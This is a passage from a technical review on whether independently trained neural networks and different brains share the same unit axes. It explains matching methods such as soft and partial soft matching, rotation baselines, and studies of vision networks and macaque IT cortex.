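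But two of those families had only three sizes each, which is too few to establish a trend. In a third, changing how the activity was normalized reversed the fixed-depth trend from 0.70 to −1.00. Shi and colleagues also found that about 88% of the links shared by two spanning trees joined nearest neighbors, so You and colleagues' global measure mostly repeats the local one. They regard global convergence as an open question, which is the right conclusion on this evidence. The coarse agreement between vision and language models, however, is well supported.

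### Why this doesn't settle the question of axes

Neighbor overlap and spanning trees depend only on the distances between stimuli, so rotation doesn't affect them, just as it doesn't affect CKA. Even if the Platonic hypothesis is entirely correct, the networks' axes could therefore be arbitrary. Networks could also share axes without converging on the same geometry, as the bar network and its version with 100 copies of one unit do.

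Chen and Bonner, Gauthaman and colleagues, and Saha and colleagues compare individual dimensions. Each shared dimension is a direction in activation space, and the response along it is a weighted sum that can include every unit or voxel. Because the weights can compensate for any rotation of a network's activations, a universal dimension could be the tuning curve of one unit in one network and a mixture of a thousand units in another.

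The bar network shows how much principal components can differ from the tuning curves of single units. Suppose the stimuli are one vertical bar, one horizontal bar, two crosses and two blanks. The first principal component is the total amount of bar, and the second is how much more vertical than horizontal bar there is. Neither is a unit's tuning curve, since the first has a correlation of 0.82 with each unit, and the second has a correlation of 0.58 with one and −0.58 with the other. In the copy rotated by 45 degrees, each component is exactly the tuning curve of one unit. Both components would have a universality of 1 whichever version was used to predict them.

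Chen and Bonner also tried replacing the regression with the single best-correlated predictor. All the scores fell, but the dimensions that had scored highest still tended to do so. Their ranking of dimensions therefore doesn't depend on regression, but this analysis doesn't test for shared axes because the target is still a principal component. In the bar example, an exact copy of the network would score only 0.82 on the first component, while the rotated copy would score 1.

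The method of Saha and colleagues could become such a test if it were also run without rotation. They allowed rotation when aligning networks, but they point out that a researcher could instead allow only reordering the units, which would treat only the units' numbering as arbitrary. Comparing how well the networks match under the two choices would show how much of the agreement depends on being free to rotate the axes.

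## How can single units be matched across two networks?

A test for shared axes needs a measure that changes when the axes are rotated but not when the units are renumbered. Researchers get such a measure by pairing units with similar tuning curves. The four main ways to do this differ in how many partners a unit may have and whether it must have one.

All four start from the same table of correlations. If every tuning curve is centered and scaled to length 1, the dot product of two curves is their Pearson correlation. Call the correlation between unit i of network X and unit j of network Y C_ij. A matching plan P gives each pair of units a weight P_ij, which can't be negative, and the plan's score is

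Σ P_ij C_ij

summed over all pairs. Each method looks for the plan with the highest score among the plans it allows.

### Semi-matching

Semi-matching, which Li and colleagues used in 2015, pairs each unit in X with the unit in Y that correlates with it most strongly. Each of the N_X units in X has a weight of 1/N_X to give away, and there is no limit on how much weight a unit in Y can receive. The score is therefore the average of the best correlations:

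s_semi(X, Y) = (1/N_X) Σ_i max_j C_ij

Matching each unit in network X to its closest counterpart in network Y is a sensible way to check whether a particular unit in X has a counterpart in Y. It works badly as a measure of similarity between the networks, because several units in X can share one partner and any number of units in Y can have none.

Khosla and Williams show the problem with three small networks. X and Y have three units each, and no unit in X correlates with any unit in Y. Z has six units, which are copies of the units in X and Y. Semi-matching gives a score of 1 for X and Z, 1 for Y and Z, and 0 for X and Y. Someone who saw only the first two scores would probably conclude that X and Y were alike. A wide layer will tend to look similar to everything because it has so many units. Forbidding units in X from sharing a partner doesn't help here, since Z has a different match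 for each of them.

Matching in the opposite direction does reveal the problem, because only half of Z's units have a counterpart in X and the score falls to 0.5. But then the same pair of networks has two different scores.

### One-to-one matching

One-to-one matching gives every unit exactly one partner, so it only works for networks of the same size N. P is a permutation matrix scaled by 1/N, so each row and each column has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1/N. The score is the average correlation between partners. It cannot exceed the semi-matching score, because it comes from the same maximization with an added constraint.

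In the bar network, the vertical-bar and horizontal-bar units are uncorrelated across the four pictures. An exact copy of the network therefore matches it with a score of 1. The copy rotated by 45 degrees has these correlations with the original:

| | Rotated unit 1 | Rotated unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical-bar unit | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Horizontal-bar unit | −0.71 | 0.71 |

Pairing the vertical-bar unit with rotated unit 1 and the horizontal-bar unit with rotated unit 2 gives an average of 0.71. The only other permutation gives 0, so the score is 0.71.

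Larger networks have far too many permutations to check: a layer with 64 units has more than 10⁸⁹. Instead, each unit's weight can be split among several partners, as long as every row and every column of P adds up to 1/N. Finding the best plan is then a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Splitting never improves the score, so the solution to this easier problem also solves the original one.

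With two units, this is easy to see. If each unit gives a share t of its weight to one partner and 1 − t to the other, the score is

½ [t(C₁₁ + C₂₂) + (1 − t)(C₁₂ + C₂₁)]

This is a straight line in t, so its maximum is at t = 0 or t = 1, and both of those are permutations. For larger networks, the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem implies that any plan with split weights is a weighted average of permutations. The plan's score is the same weighted average of those permutations' scores, and an average can't exceed the best of the values that go into it. (If several permutations tie for the best score, mixtures of them do equally well.)

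Requiring every unit to have its own partner can produce bad pairs. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six filters to represent faces where another uses five. Five of the six could then have good partners, but the sixth would be paired with an almost unrelated filter, even though both networks represent faces equally well.

### Soft matching

Khosla and Williams extended one-to-one matching to networks of different sizes. Their method, soft matching, still lets a unit's weight be split among several units in the other network, but changes the totals so that each row of P adds up to 1/N_X and each column to 1/N_Y. All of each unit's weight is therefore matched, and each network has a total weight of 1.

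Suppose X is the bar network and Y has a vertical-bar unit, a horizontal-bar unit and a cross unit. Each unit in X has a weight of 1/2, but each unit in Y can receive only 1/3. Each bar unit in X therefore gives 1/3 to its exact counterpart and the remaining 1/6 to the cross unit, with which it has a correlation of 0.58. The score is 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.58 = 0.86.

In the three-network example, each unit in X has a weight of 1/3, and its copy in Z can take only half of that. The other half has to go to units that don't correlate with it, so the score is 0.5 in both directions. When the networks are the same size, soft matching gives the same result as one-to-one matching, so the bar network and its rotated copy still score 0.71.

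The plan that maximizes the correlation also minimizes the average squared distance between matched tuning curves. The square root of that average is the soft matching distance, also called the 2-Wasserstein distance. For curves of length 1, it equals √(2 − 2s), where s is the score. It obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from X to Y is never more than the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. Two networks that are both very close to a third must therefore be close to each other, which semi-matching does not guarantee. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends soft matching to layers, matching the layers of two networks at the same time as the units within them.

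Soft matching compares the proportions of different kinds of unit as well as their tuning, which is a less obvious weakness. If the bar network is compared with the version that has 100 copies of the vertical-bar unit, the score is only 0.51, because most of the horizontal-bar unit's weight has to be matched to vertical-bar units. Semi-matching gives 1 in both directions, since every unit has a counterpart. A low soft matching score can therefore mean that two networks have different units, or the same units in different proportions. Uneven sampling by electrodes can lower the score, just as it can lower RSA and CKA scores.

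### Partial soft matching

Soft matching also assumes that every unit should have a counterpart. Brain recordings usually contain noisy or inactive units that have none, and a network may have units that the other network lacks. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, let some of the weight go unused. Each row of the matching plan adds up to at most 1/N_X, each column to at most 1/N_Y, and the whole plan to a chosen fraction s between 0 and 1. Dividing the weighted sum of correlations by s gives the average correlation of the matched units.

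The table shows how the four methods score two of the examples above, with the reverse direction in brackets where a method has one.

| Method | Weight each unit in X gives | Weight each unit in Y receives | X and Z | Bar network and 100-copy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-matching | 1/N_X | any amount | 1 (0.5) | 1 (1) |
| One-to-one matching | 1/N, to one partner | 1/N, from one partner | undefined | undefined |
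| Soft matching | 1/N_X | 1/N_Y | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Partial soft matching, s = 0.5 | at most 1/N_X | at most 1/N_Y | 1 | 1 |

Choosing s is difficult because researchers don't usually know in advance how many units have counterparts. Kapoor and colleagues compute the best plan for a range of values and plot its total mismatch, which is higher when the paired units have less similar tuning. At low values of s, the plan uses only the best pairs, so increasing s adds little mismatch. Once the good pairs run out, the mismatch grows faster. They choose the value of s at which the curve bends most sharply, a rule of thumb known as the L-curve method.

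They tested this on simulated networks of 120 and 190 units. In each network, 100 units had a true counterpart in the other, and the rest were random noise. The L-curve method selected s = 90/190, or about 0.47. The correct value is 100/190, or about 0.53, because each unit in the larger network carries only 1/190 of the weight. The selected value was therefore slightly too low, but the method discarded the noise.

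Selecting s from the bend in the curve doesn't work when match quality declines smoothly from the best pairs to the worst, because the curve then has no real bend. A selected value at one end of the range is a typical sign of failure. Kapoor and colleagues recommend looking at the curve before trusting the result, and summarizing the scores across all values of s if there is no clear bend. Smooth decline seems quite likely in trained networks, which may have no sharp line between shared and unshared units.

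A second simulation compared how closely two models resembled a reference network of 100 units. Model A had counterparts for all 100, plus 60 units of pure noise. Model B had 100 units, 80 of which had counterparts in the reference network. Matched units depended on the same hidden factors but with independently drawn weights, so their tuning curves differed somewhat.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
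| Soft matching | 0.339 | 0.415 |
| Partial soft matching | 0.715 | 0.645 |

Kapoor and colleagues count A as the correct choice, so partial matching succeeds and soft matching fails. Under soft matching's constraints, each reference unit has a weight of 1/100, but its partner in A can receive only 1/160, so 37.5% of the weight goes to units that aren't true partners, compared with 20% for B.

I think soft matching's answer is wrong only because the 60 extra units are noise. If they were working parts of model A, 62.5% of A's units would have counterparts in the reference network, compared with 80% of B's, so it would be reasonable to call B more similar. Partial matching is a better choice when we have independent reason to think the leftover units are noise, such as inconsistent responses to a repeated stimulus.

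In partial matching, the average correlation of the matched units can only stay the same or rise as s falls, because the plan can drop its worst pairs. Two networks that share one unit in twenty could get a perfect score at s = 0.05. A partial score is therefore hard to interpret without its value of s, and scores with different values of s aren't directly comparable.

The measure also violates the triangle inequality. With s = 0.5, network Z is at distance 0 from both X and Y, but X and Y are far apart. Semi-matching had the same problem. Kapoor and colleagues therefore describe their measure as a tool for comparison rather than a true distance, and point to recent variants of partial matching that satisfy the inequality.

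Computing time is a smaller problem. Computing one plan for n units takes about n³ log n steps, the same as soft matching. Ranking every unit by how well it matches requires n plans, which is no faster than deleting the units one at a time and matching again, but one plan is enough to find, say, the best-matched 10%. Kapoor and colleagues tested a shortcut, which was to run ordinary soft matching and keep the units with the highest correlations. It discarded units that were important to the overall match.

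### How well do arbitrary axes match?

The rotated bar network's score of 0.71 shows that a fairly high score is possible without shared axes. Such a score is harder to reach in larger networks. Suppose Y is a rotated copy of X, and X has n uncorrelated units with equal variance. The table of correlations is then the rotation matrix Q. If the rotation spreads every unit evenly over all the new units, each correlation is 1/√n or −1/√n. The best possible score is therefore 0.71 with two units, 0.5 with four and at most 0.1 with 100.

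A random rotation is less even, and matching takes advantage of the pairs that happen to be close. *How many entries of a typical orthogonal matrix can be approximated* treats entries of a random rotation matrix as normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√n. *Gaussian Assignment Process* (2021) proves that, in a large n × n table of independent standard normal values, the best one-to-one assignment adds up to about n√(2 ln n). Putting these together gives a chance score of roughly

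√(2 ln n / n)

The formula gives 0.30 for 100 units, 0.12 for 1,000 and 0.04 for 10,000. These are rough estimates, because the entries of a rotation matrix aren't fully independent and the formula's values are too high for small n.

Real networks can score much higher than this by chance, because their units are correlated. If a layer's activity varies mainly along a few directions, most rotated units are mixtures of the same few signals, so pairs that look alike are easy to find. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, found that one layer of an image classifier still scored 0.739 after a random rotation. Interpreting a matching score of 0.7 therefore requires knowing what the same layer scores when rotated.

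### The rotation test

The rotation test provides that comparison. A researcher first finds the best matching plan for X and Y and its score. They then draw a random rotation Q, with every rotation equally likely, multiply X by it, and find the best plan for XQ and Y from scratch to see whether the score drops. The new match is necessary because the old plan would fit badly after almost any rotation, even one that only renumbered the units.

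Khosla and Williams also rotate X gradually. They compute fractional powers of the rotation,

Q^α = exp(α log Q)

where exp and log are the matrix exponential and logarithm. At α = 0 nothing has moved, and at α = 1 the rotation is complete. Any rotation can be broken down into turns within separate planes, and raising it to the power α multiplies the angle of each turn by α. Reflections have to be excluded, because there is no continuous path from the original axes to their mirror image.

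For the bar network and a rotation of 45 degrees, the score is the cosine of the angle turned so far. It falls from 1 to 0.98 at α = 0.25, 0.92 at α = 0.5, 0.83 at α = 0.75 and 0.71 at α = 1. The score falls slowly at first because small rotations hardly change any tuning curve.

Khosla and Williams treat a steady decline in the match as evidence for the convergent basis hypothesis. A steady decline is more informative than a single drop because it shows that even a slight rotation in the chosen direction doesn't improve the match. However, a random rotation turns the axes in only one of a huge number of possible directions, so the native axes can pass this test and still match much less well than the best rotation, as de Varda and colleagues found in language models.

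### What does a drop prove?

A drop in the score shows that the axes of the two networks are nonrandomly related. It doesn't show that individual units have counterparts, because the score could fall without them in at least two ways.

Properties that the two codes share, such as being sparse (each unit is silent most of the time) or non-negative, don't explain the drop by themselves. Pearson correlation subtracts each unit's average, so two unrelated non-negative codes have correlations near zero both before and after rotation. The same is true of unrelated sparse codes.

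The situation changes if all the units also share a signal. Suppose high-contrast pictures increase the response of every unit in both networks, and this accounts for half of each unit's variance, while the other half is different in every unit. Any unit in X then has a correlation of 0.5 with any unit in Y, so the matching score is 0.5. A random rotation mixes the units with positive and negative weights, so about half of the rotated units respond less when contrast increases. The average correlation falls to around zero, even though no unit in X had a particular counterpart in Y. This scenario is more plausible when units are non-negative, because a stronger input often increases activity throughout the layer.

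A researcher can check for this by pairing the units at random, without any rotation. In this example, random pairing also gives 0.5, so the matching itself contributed nothing. Alternatively, the researcher could use only rotations that leave the sum of all the units unchanged, which would preserve the shared signal and make the drop disappear.

A drop can also occur when two networks have the same kind of tuning but not the same units. Suppose each network has 36 units with narrow, bell-shaped tuning for the angle of a bar, spaced 5 degrees apart, and the second network's preferred angles are all shifted by 2.5 degrees. If the tuning curves have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, each curve has a correlation of 0.93 with the nearest curve in the other network. A random rotation turns the curves into irregular ones that match much less well. But the starting weights could have determined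 the shift, and any other shift would have worked equally well. The drop would therefore be evidence that narrow tuning is special, but it wouldn't show that there is anything special about those 36 preferred angles.

### Non-negative units and the controls

Non-negativity could also be a genuine cause of shared axes. ReLU outputs are never negative, and a rotation matrix with no negative entries can only renumber the units. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) argue from this that a rotation that turns one set of ReLU outputs into another must be a permutation.

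This argument works only if the responses reach the edges of the allowed region. They do in the bar network, where one picture activates only unit 1 and another only unit 2, so even a slight rotation makes a response negative. But if the only responses were (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the axes could turn by up to 26 degrees in either direction without making any response negative. Non-negativity therefore constrains the axes much more tightly when the code is also sparse enough for units to be active on their own.

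*Complete or Sparse* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that non-negativity and sparsity can lead to shared axes. It trained encoders to recover five hidden variables from scrambled observations, and used one-to-one matching to measure whether each unit corresponded to one variable. An encoder with non-negative outputs found the right axes, but slowly. In a sparse version with ReLU outputs, progress could also be slow and depended substantially on the starting weights.

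Most of the controls in the papers on matching do not test for a signal shared by all the units. Kapoor and colleagues also scored their matches on ImageNet classifiers with rank correlation, to check that a few extreme responses weren't dominating the scores, and got nearly identical results. They represented each channel by its response at the center of the image, and using a random position instead made little difference. A shared signal would survive both changes, so neither control would detect it.

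Comparisons with untrained networks are more relevant, but their results conflict. Kapoor and colleagues found lower scores for untrained networks than for trained ones. Brown and colleagues used one-to-one matching on smaller image classifiers and found that two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones at all but the narrowest widths. The two papers used different networks and images, and Brown and colleagues averaged over all layers and measured covariance, which may explain the conflict. Their result is still a strong reason for caution about raw scores, since untrained networks can't have converged on learned features. It is less of a problem for the rotation test, which compares a trained network with a rotated version of itself. Running that test on untrained networks would show how much of the drop comes from the architecture and the images.

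Partial matching lets researchers repeat the rotation test on only the best-matched units. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla did this with two image classifiers, choosing the best matches anew after each rotation, and rotation lowered the score at every value of s they tried. The effect therefore probably doesn't come only from many mediocre matches. The result doesn't rule out a shared signal, because the units that carry such a signal most strongly would be among the best matched.

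A random rotation is also a fairly weak baseline. It usually mixes the units thoroughly and produces negative responses, which a ReLU layer can't output, so the native axes might outperform it without being especially good. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, added a harder comparison, the network's principal components. They used all of a network's units to predict fMRI responses, then measured how well the few units with the largest regression weights could predict the responses on their own. They repeated this with randomly rotated axes and with principal components. In some transformers, the native units did as well as the principal components, while the random axes did worse. The layers they tested had no nonlinearity at their output, so a non-negativity constraint on those outputs can't explain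 the result.

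## Do independently trained vision networks learn the same units?

The first researchers to compare units with random directions (arbitrary weighted sums of units) in a vision network studied one network at a time. They tested for alignment, meaning whether single units pick out more recognizable features than random directions do. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that single units don't. In a network trained on handwritten digits, they found that the digits that most strongly activated a given unit, out of a set the network hadn't seen in training, shared a visible feature. The digits with the highest values along a random direction also shared one, such as a loop at the lower left.

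One weakness of this method is that people can find a common feature in almost any small set of digits. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this judgment with a count. They used photographs with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colors and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they selected the image positions where its response was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the area that each concept covered. The score was the area the two shared divided by the total area they covered. They counted a unit as a detector of its best concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, but raising or lowering it didn't change how the networks ranked.

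In an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, randomly rotating the 256 units of the last convolutional layer caused an 80% drop in the number of different concepts the units detected, even though the rotation removed no information. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the test on two more AlexNets, one trained on a different collection of scenes and the other on ImageNet, which contains 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Rotation made the units of both networks less interpretable. For most concepts, the best original unit also detected the concept better than the best rotated unit.

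This is much stronger evidence than the digits provide, although it depends on the accuracy of the labels. Among the units in the scene network's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. The two findings are also partly compatible, because a fifth of the detected concepts remained after rotation, which shows that random directions sometimes match a concept, though less often than units do.

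Even so, Bau and colleagues' rotation test is evidence of alignment, not of convergence, which requires comparing two networks.

### The first unit-by-unit comparison

In 2015, Li and colleagues compared four networks that had almost the same design as AlexNet and were trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. They correlated the units of one network with those of another across ImageNet's validation images. All four networks had similar accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%.

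In the first layer, the best-matched units had correlations near 1 and the worst-matched about 0.3. The matches were much worse in later layers.

| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

The choice of correlation doesn't explain the missing matches. Li and colleagues also tried mutual information, which picks up nonlinear relationships, and got similar results. Seven of the eight best matches in the first layer stayed the same.

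They next asked whether a unit with no single good match in another network might correspond to a few units together. They predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the units in another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, a moderate penalty raised the prediction error from 0.170 to 0.172. A stronger penalty left an average of 4.7 units in each sum and raised the error to 0.235. In the second layer, sums averaging 2.5 units gave an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 without any penalty. For comparison, the heaviest penalty they tried gave an error of about 0.5 in every layer.

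Some of these units formed recognizable groups. In the second layer, for example, four units in one network and three in another all responded to green objects. Li and colleagues concluded that networks share small subspaces but differ in the specific axes within them. They described the first two layers as containing some features that belong to one unit and others spread over a few.

The sparse sums are also some evidence against the arbitrary basis hypothesis. If one 96-unit layer were a randomly rotated version of another, each unit would be a mixture of nearly all 96 units in the other network, and a sum of only five would usually predict it badly. However, units in the same layer are often correlated, so a short sum can more easily replace a long one. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis on a rotated network, so it isn't clear how much of the sparsity comes from shared axes.

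The method predicted poorly in the third, fourth and fifth layers, even without a penalty. In the fifth layer, the error was slightly larger with no penalty (0.484) than with the heaviest one (0.477). Removing the penalty can't make the best possible fit to the data worse, so training probably hadn't found the best weights. These results therefore don't show that the networks' deeper layers had nothing in common.

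The table is also hard to interpret without a rotated baseline. If the units in a layer were uncorrelated, the chance formula for a rotated copy would give an average match of about 0.31 with 96 units and 0.18 with 384. The worst matches in the first layer may be no better than chance, while a correlation of 0.4 in the fourth layer could be well above chance and still count as no match. Correlations between units raise the chance level by an unknown amount.

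Correlation also doesn't measure how strongly a unit responds. A second-layer unit that responds to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar units in two others averaged about 27. Units with similar tuning can therefore differ considerably in how much they contribute to the geometry.

### Rotating one of the networks

Khosla and Williams supplied the missing baseline by applying their gradual rotation test to an early and a late layer of small convolutional image classifiers. They first compared two copies of ResNet20 that had started from different random weights. They then compared ResNet20 with VGG16, which has a different design, and finally compared networks trained on different image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

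In all three comparisons, the native axes matched best, and the match worsened steadily as the rotation increased. The result for different designs is the most informative, because two networks with the same design could share axes due to some peculiarity of that design. Changing the images was a milder test, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have different categories but both consist of tiny photographs from the same larger collection.

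Kapoor and colleagues ran a much larger study in 2025. For each of four convolutional architectures, they trained pairs of networks from different random weights, separately on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. They then compared each convolutional layer with its counterpart in the paired network, using linear regression, Procrustes alignment and one-to-one matching.

Linear regression gave the highest scores in every network, with Procrustes close behind and one-to-one matching lowest. Because regression did only slightly better than Procrustes, a rotation alone recovers most of what the two networks have in common. The rotation is needed, though, because pairing up the units as they are recovers less. All three scores declined with layer depth. Under soft matching, layers at similar depths resembled each other most, even in networks of different designs.

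The table gives the one-to-one matching scores before and after a random rotation. Each range spans the lowest to highest scores across a network's layers, so the ends of different ranges may come from different layers. Kapoor and colleagues expressed the difference as a percentage of the rotated score. The last column converts this to the percentage of the unrotated score that was lost.

| Network | Training images | Native axes | Rotated axes | Share of score lost |
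|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 9% to 67% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 64% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 18% to 45% |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 30% to 47% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.22 to 0.69 | 6% to 34% |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-100 | 0.25 to 0.83 | 0.24 to 0.83 | −3% to 26% |
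| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 0.28 to 0.77 | 0.24 to 0.66 | 5% to 39% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 0.27 to 0.76 | 0.23 to 0.68 | 2% to 26% |

Rotation almost always lowered the score, but by amounts that varied widely between layers. The effect was largest in a ResNet18 layer whose native score was three times its rotated one. Given the ranges in the table, that layer's score must have fallen from at least 0.46 to at most 0.24. One layer of the ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100 matched slightly better after rotation, but a change that small could easily depend on which random rotation the researchers drew.

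These differences matter more than statistical significance, because with enough test images even a tiny advantage for the native axes becomes significant. An advantage of 3% would hardly justify treating single units as special, but an advantage of 200% is a good reason to do so, at least in that layer. The effect was also generally smaller on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, so the strength of the evidence depends on the training images as well as the layer.

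The labels used in training don't explain the shared axes. Kapoor and colleagues also trained two ResNet50 networks without category labels, using Momentum Contrast, in which a network learns to recognize altered versions of the same photograph. Rotation still lowered the networks' average matching score, though only by about 15%. In vision transformers, which have a different design, rotation didn't lower the score at all, as discussed in a later section.

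### Early training and unfamiliar images

Kapoor and colleagues also measured when networks become similar during training. Most of the similarity appeared in the first epoch (the first pass through the training images), long before accuracy stopped improving. This was also true when they compared networks at each stage with a fully trained one. They made this comparison to check whether the networks had looked alike at each stage because they were following the same path toward a solution.

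Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the images and the network's design drive convergence more than the final solution to the task does. The timing only partly supports this, because one epoch on ImageNet includes more than a million labeled photographs, and a network can learn a lot about the task from those. They acknowledge that they didn't measure when within the epoch the similarity appeared.

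Training raised the average similarity between networks much more in the deeper layers, by 494% in the second half of the layers compared with 145% in the first half. Similarity in the earliest layers hardly changed, and in some cases training slightly reduced it. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to the nearly linear processing in those layers, which makes even untrained networks easy to align.

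The ImageNet networks were also tested on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy pictures, and objects covered in the texture of something else. The early layers stayed about as similar across networks as on ordinary photographs, but the deeper layers became less similar. They were least alike on the image sets where the networks were least accurate.

All of these results on training and unusual images come from Procrustes alignment, which ignores rotation. They show when the geometry becomes similar and on which images it stays similar, but the axes could behave differently. Two networks might reach a common geometry in the first epoch and their units come to match over the rest of training, or their units might match from the start. Running the rotation test at each stage of training would distinguish these possibilities. Running it on unusual images would show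 whether units that match on ordinary photographs also match on sketches.

### Which units have partners, and how many?

Units vary at least as much as layers do. In their 2026 work on partial matching, Kapoor and colleagues found that rotation lowered the score even among the best-matched units in every convolutional layer of two ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 networks.

They also examined what the matched units respond to. They used optimization to create a maximally exciting image for individual units, a synthetic picture adjusted step by step to make the unit respond as strongly as possible. To limit meaningless detail, the procedure penalized roughness and randomly shifted or cropped the picture between steps. The images were nearly identical for pairs from the best-matched 10% of units and clearly different for pairs from the worst-matched 10%.

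This comparison is useful because the synthetic images weren't used to match the units. Two units could have similar tuning curves on a set of photographs only because they respond to different features that often occur together, such as water and boats. Their maximally exciting images would then probably differ. The comparison is also some evidence that the drop under rotation doesn't come only from a signal shared by every unit. If such a signal determined what the units preferred, the badly matched pairs would have had similar images too.

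Kapoor and colleagues presented only a few example pairs of units and judged their similarity by eye. These examples show that some units in separately trained networks detect nearly the same thing, but not how common such units are.

*Complete or Sparse* compared four networks trained on photographs, two convolutional and two transformers. For each unit, it computed an automatic score of how selectively the unit responds to a single concept, and the unit's highest correlation, positive or negative, with any unit in another network. More selective units tended to have closer matches in all twelve comparisons, counting each pair of networks once in each direction. This suggests that the units that are easiest to interpret are also the most likely to reappear in another network, so studies that select easily interpreted units as examples will tend to overstate how much networks share.

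The number of units with no partner is harder to determine. Li and colleagues counted them directly and found 17% to 92%, depending on the layer, but they used a single network design and an arbitrary threshold. Partial matching doesn't provide a count, because the researcher chooses what fraction of the units to match.

The averages in the 2025 audit do limit what share of matched pairs can have a correlation above 0.5. The lowest matching score in the ImageNet networks was 0.202. If no pair in that layer has a negative correlation, at most about 40% can reach 0.5, since a larger share would raise the average. The highest score was 0.799, which is possible only if at least about 60% of the pairs in that layer exceed 0.5. Both results agree with Li and colleagues' finding that most units have a partner in some layers and most have none in others.

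A correlation of 0.5 is a fairly weak match, since one unit then accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. Its significance also depends on the layer. A correlation of 0.5 would be worse than a typical match between arbitrary axes in the ResNet50 layer that still averaged 0.74 after a random rotation, but much better than one in a layer with a rotated score of 0.15. A more informative count would include only the units whose best match is clearly better than the best match they get from rotated versions of the other network. This count can't be calculated from either study, because Li and colleagues had no rotated networks to compare with and the 2025 audit gives only averages for whole layers.

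## Do different brains share the same axes?

No two brains have exactly the same axes. In *Matching Object Representations in Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Kiani and Bandettini argued that neurons cannot be matched one-to-one between individuals, because individuals have different numbers of neurons. But privileged axes don't require a perfect pairing, only a better match than rotated axes would give. Soft matching can measure this in populations of different sizes.

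Khosla and colleagues made the broadest claim that brains share axes in a preprint first posted in June 2024. They tested several types of neural data from different brain systems, but their 2025 conference abstract gives neither the species nor the size of the effect. The abstract is evidence that the axes aren't arbitrary, but it therefore doesn't show how closely the units of one brain match those of another.

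### Neurons in eight monkeys

More specific results come from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys, a high-level visual area essential for recognizing objects. In *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, Kar and DiCarlo (2025) recorded responses to 640 images in eight macaques. They compared the monkeys by matching neurons one to one, and by using linear regression to predict each neuron's responses in one monkey from those of many neurons in another.

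To see what different kinds of variation would look like, they also simulated monkeys using the activations of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Some simulated monkeys were identical copies, while others were linear or nonlinear transformations of the original, or a mixture of both.

The one-to-one match between real monkeys was significantly above zero but far from complete. Kar and DiCarlo concluded that the monkeys' IT representations aren't identical, but that some neurons probably have nearly identical counterparts. Regression explained about 60% of the variance, even after a correction for the limited number of recorded neurons.

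The 60% figure counts against the simplest version of either hypothesis about axes. Regression can undo any rotation, so if the monkeys differed only in their axes, regression should have explained nearly all the variance that wasn't noise. Kar and DiCarlo attribute the shortfall to nonlinear differences between individuals.

The one-to-one result is harder to interpret because even a randomly rotated population would score above zero. The evidence for shared axes would be stronger if the real match scored higher than the linearly transformed copies, or if rotating the recordings lowered the score.

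The incomplete match doesn't show that counterparts are missing either. Suppose every monkey's IT cortex contained the same 1,000 kinds of neuron, all equally common, and the electrodes recorded 100 neurons at random in each animal. The chance that a given neuron had a match of the same kind in the other monkey's sample would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Most neurons would have no recorded counterpart, even though the two brains had the same kinds.

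### What can a voxel's axis mean?

Most comparisons between people use fMRI. A voxel about two millimeters across averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, which hides most of the differences between individual neurons.

Suppose a voxel averages the responses of 100,000 neurons, each with a variance of 1. A tenth of each neuron's variance comes from a signal that all of them share, and the rest is independent. Averaging leaves the shared signal's variance at 0.1 but reduces the independent variance to 0.9/100,000, or 0.000009, so the shared signal accounts for more than 99.9% of the voxel's variance. Two people's voxels could therefore match almost perfectly even if nine tenths of the variance in every neuron had no counterpart in the other person.

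fMRI can also miss axes that two brains share. If two people had the same set of neurons scattered at random through the cortex, every voxel would contain much the same mixture, and fMRI would show hardly any distinct axes. A voxel's axis therefore depends on which similarly tuned neurons sit close together, so a match between voxels is stronger evidence of a shared map than of shared neurons.

*Heterogeneous Redistribution of Facial Subcategory Information Within and Outside the Face-Selective Domain* compared the activity of small groups of neurons in macaque IT cortex with electrical signals that sum over larger areas. Summing over distances of up to several millimeters strengthened the early, slow signals that distinguish faces from other things, but weakened the later, faster signals about a face's species, viewpoint and identity. Averaging within voxels may similarly exaggerate how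 much of the brain's code consists of broad categories.

### Matching voxels between two people

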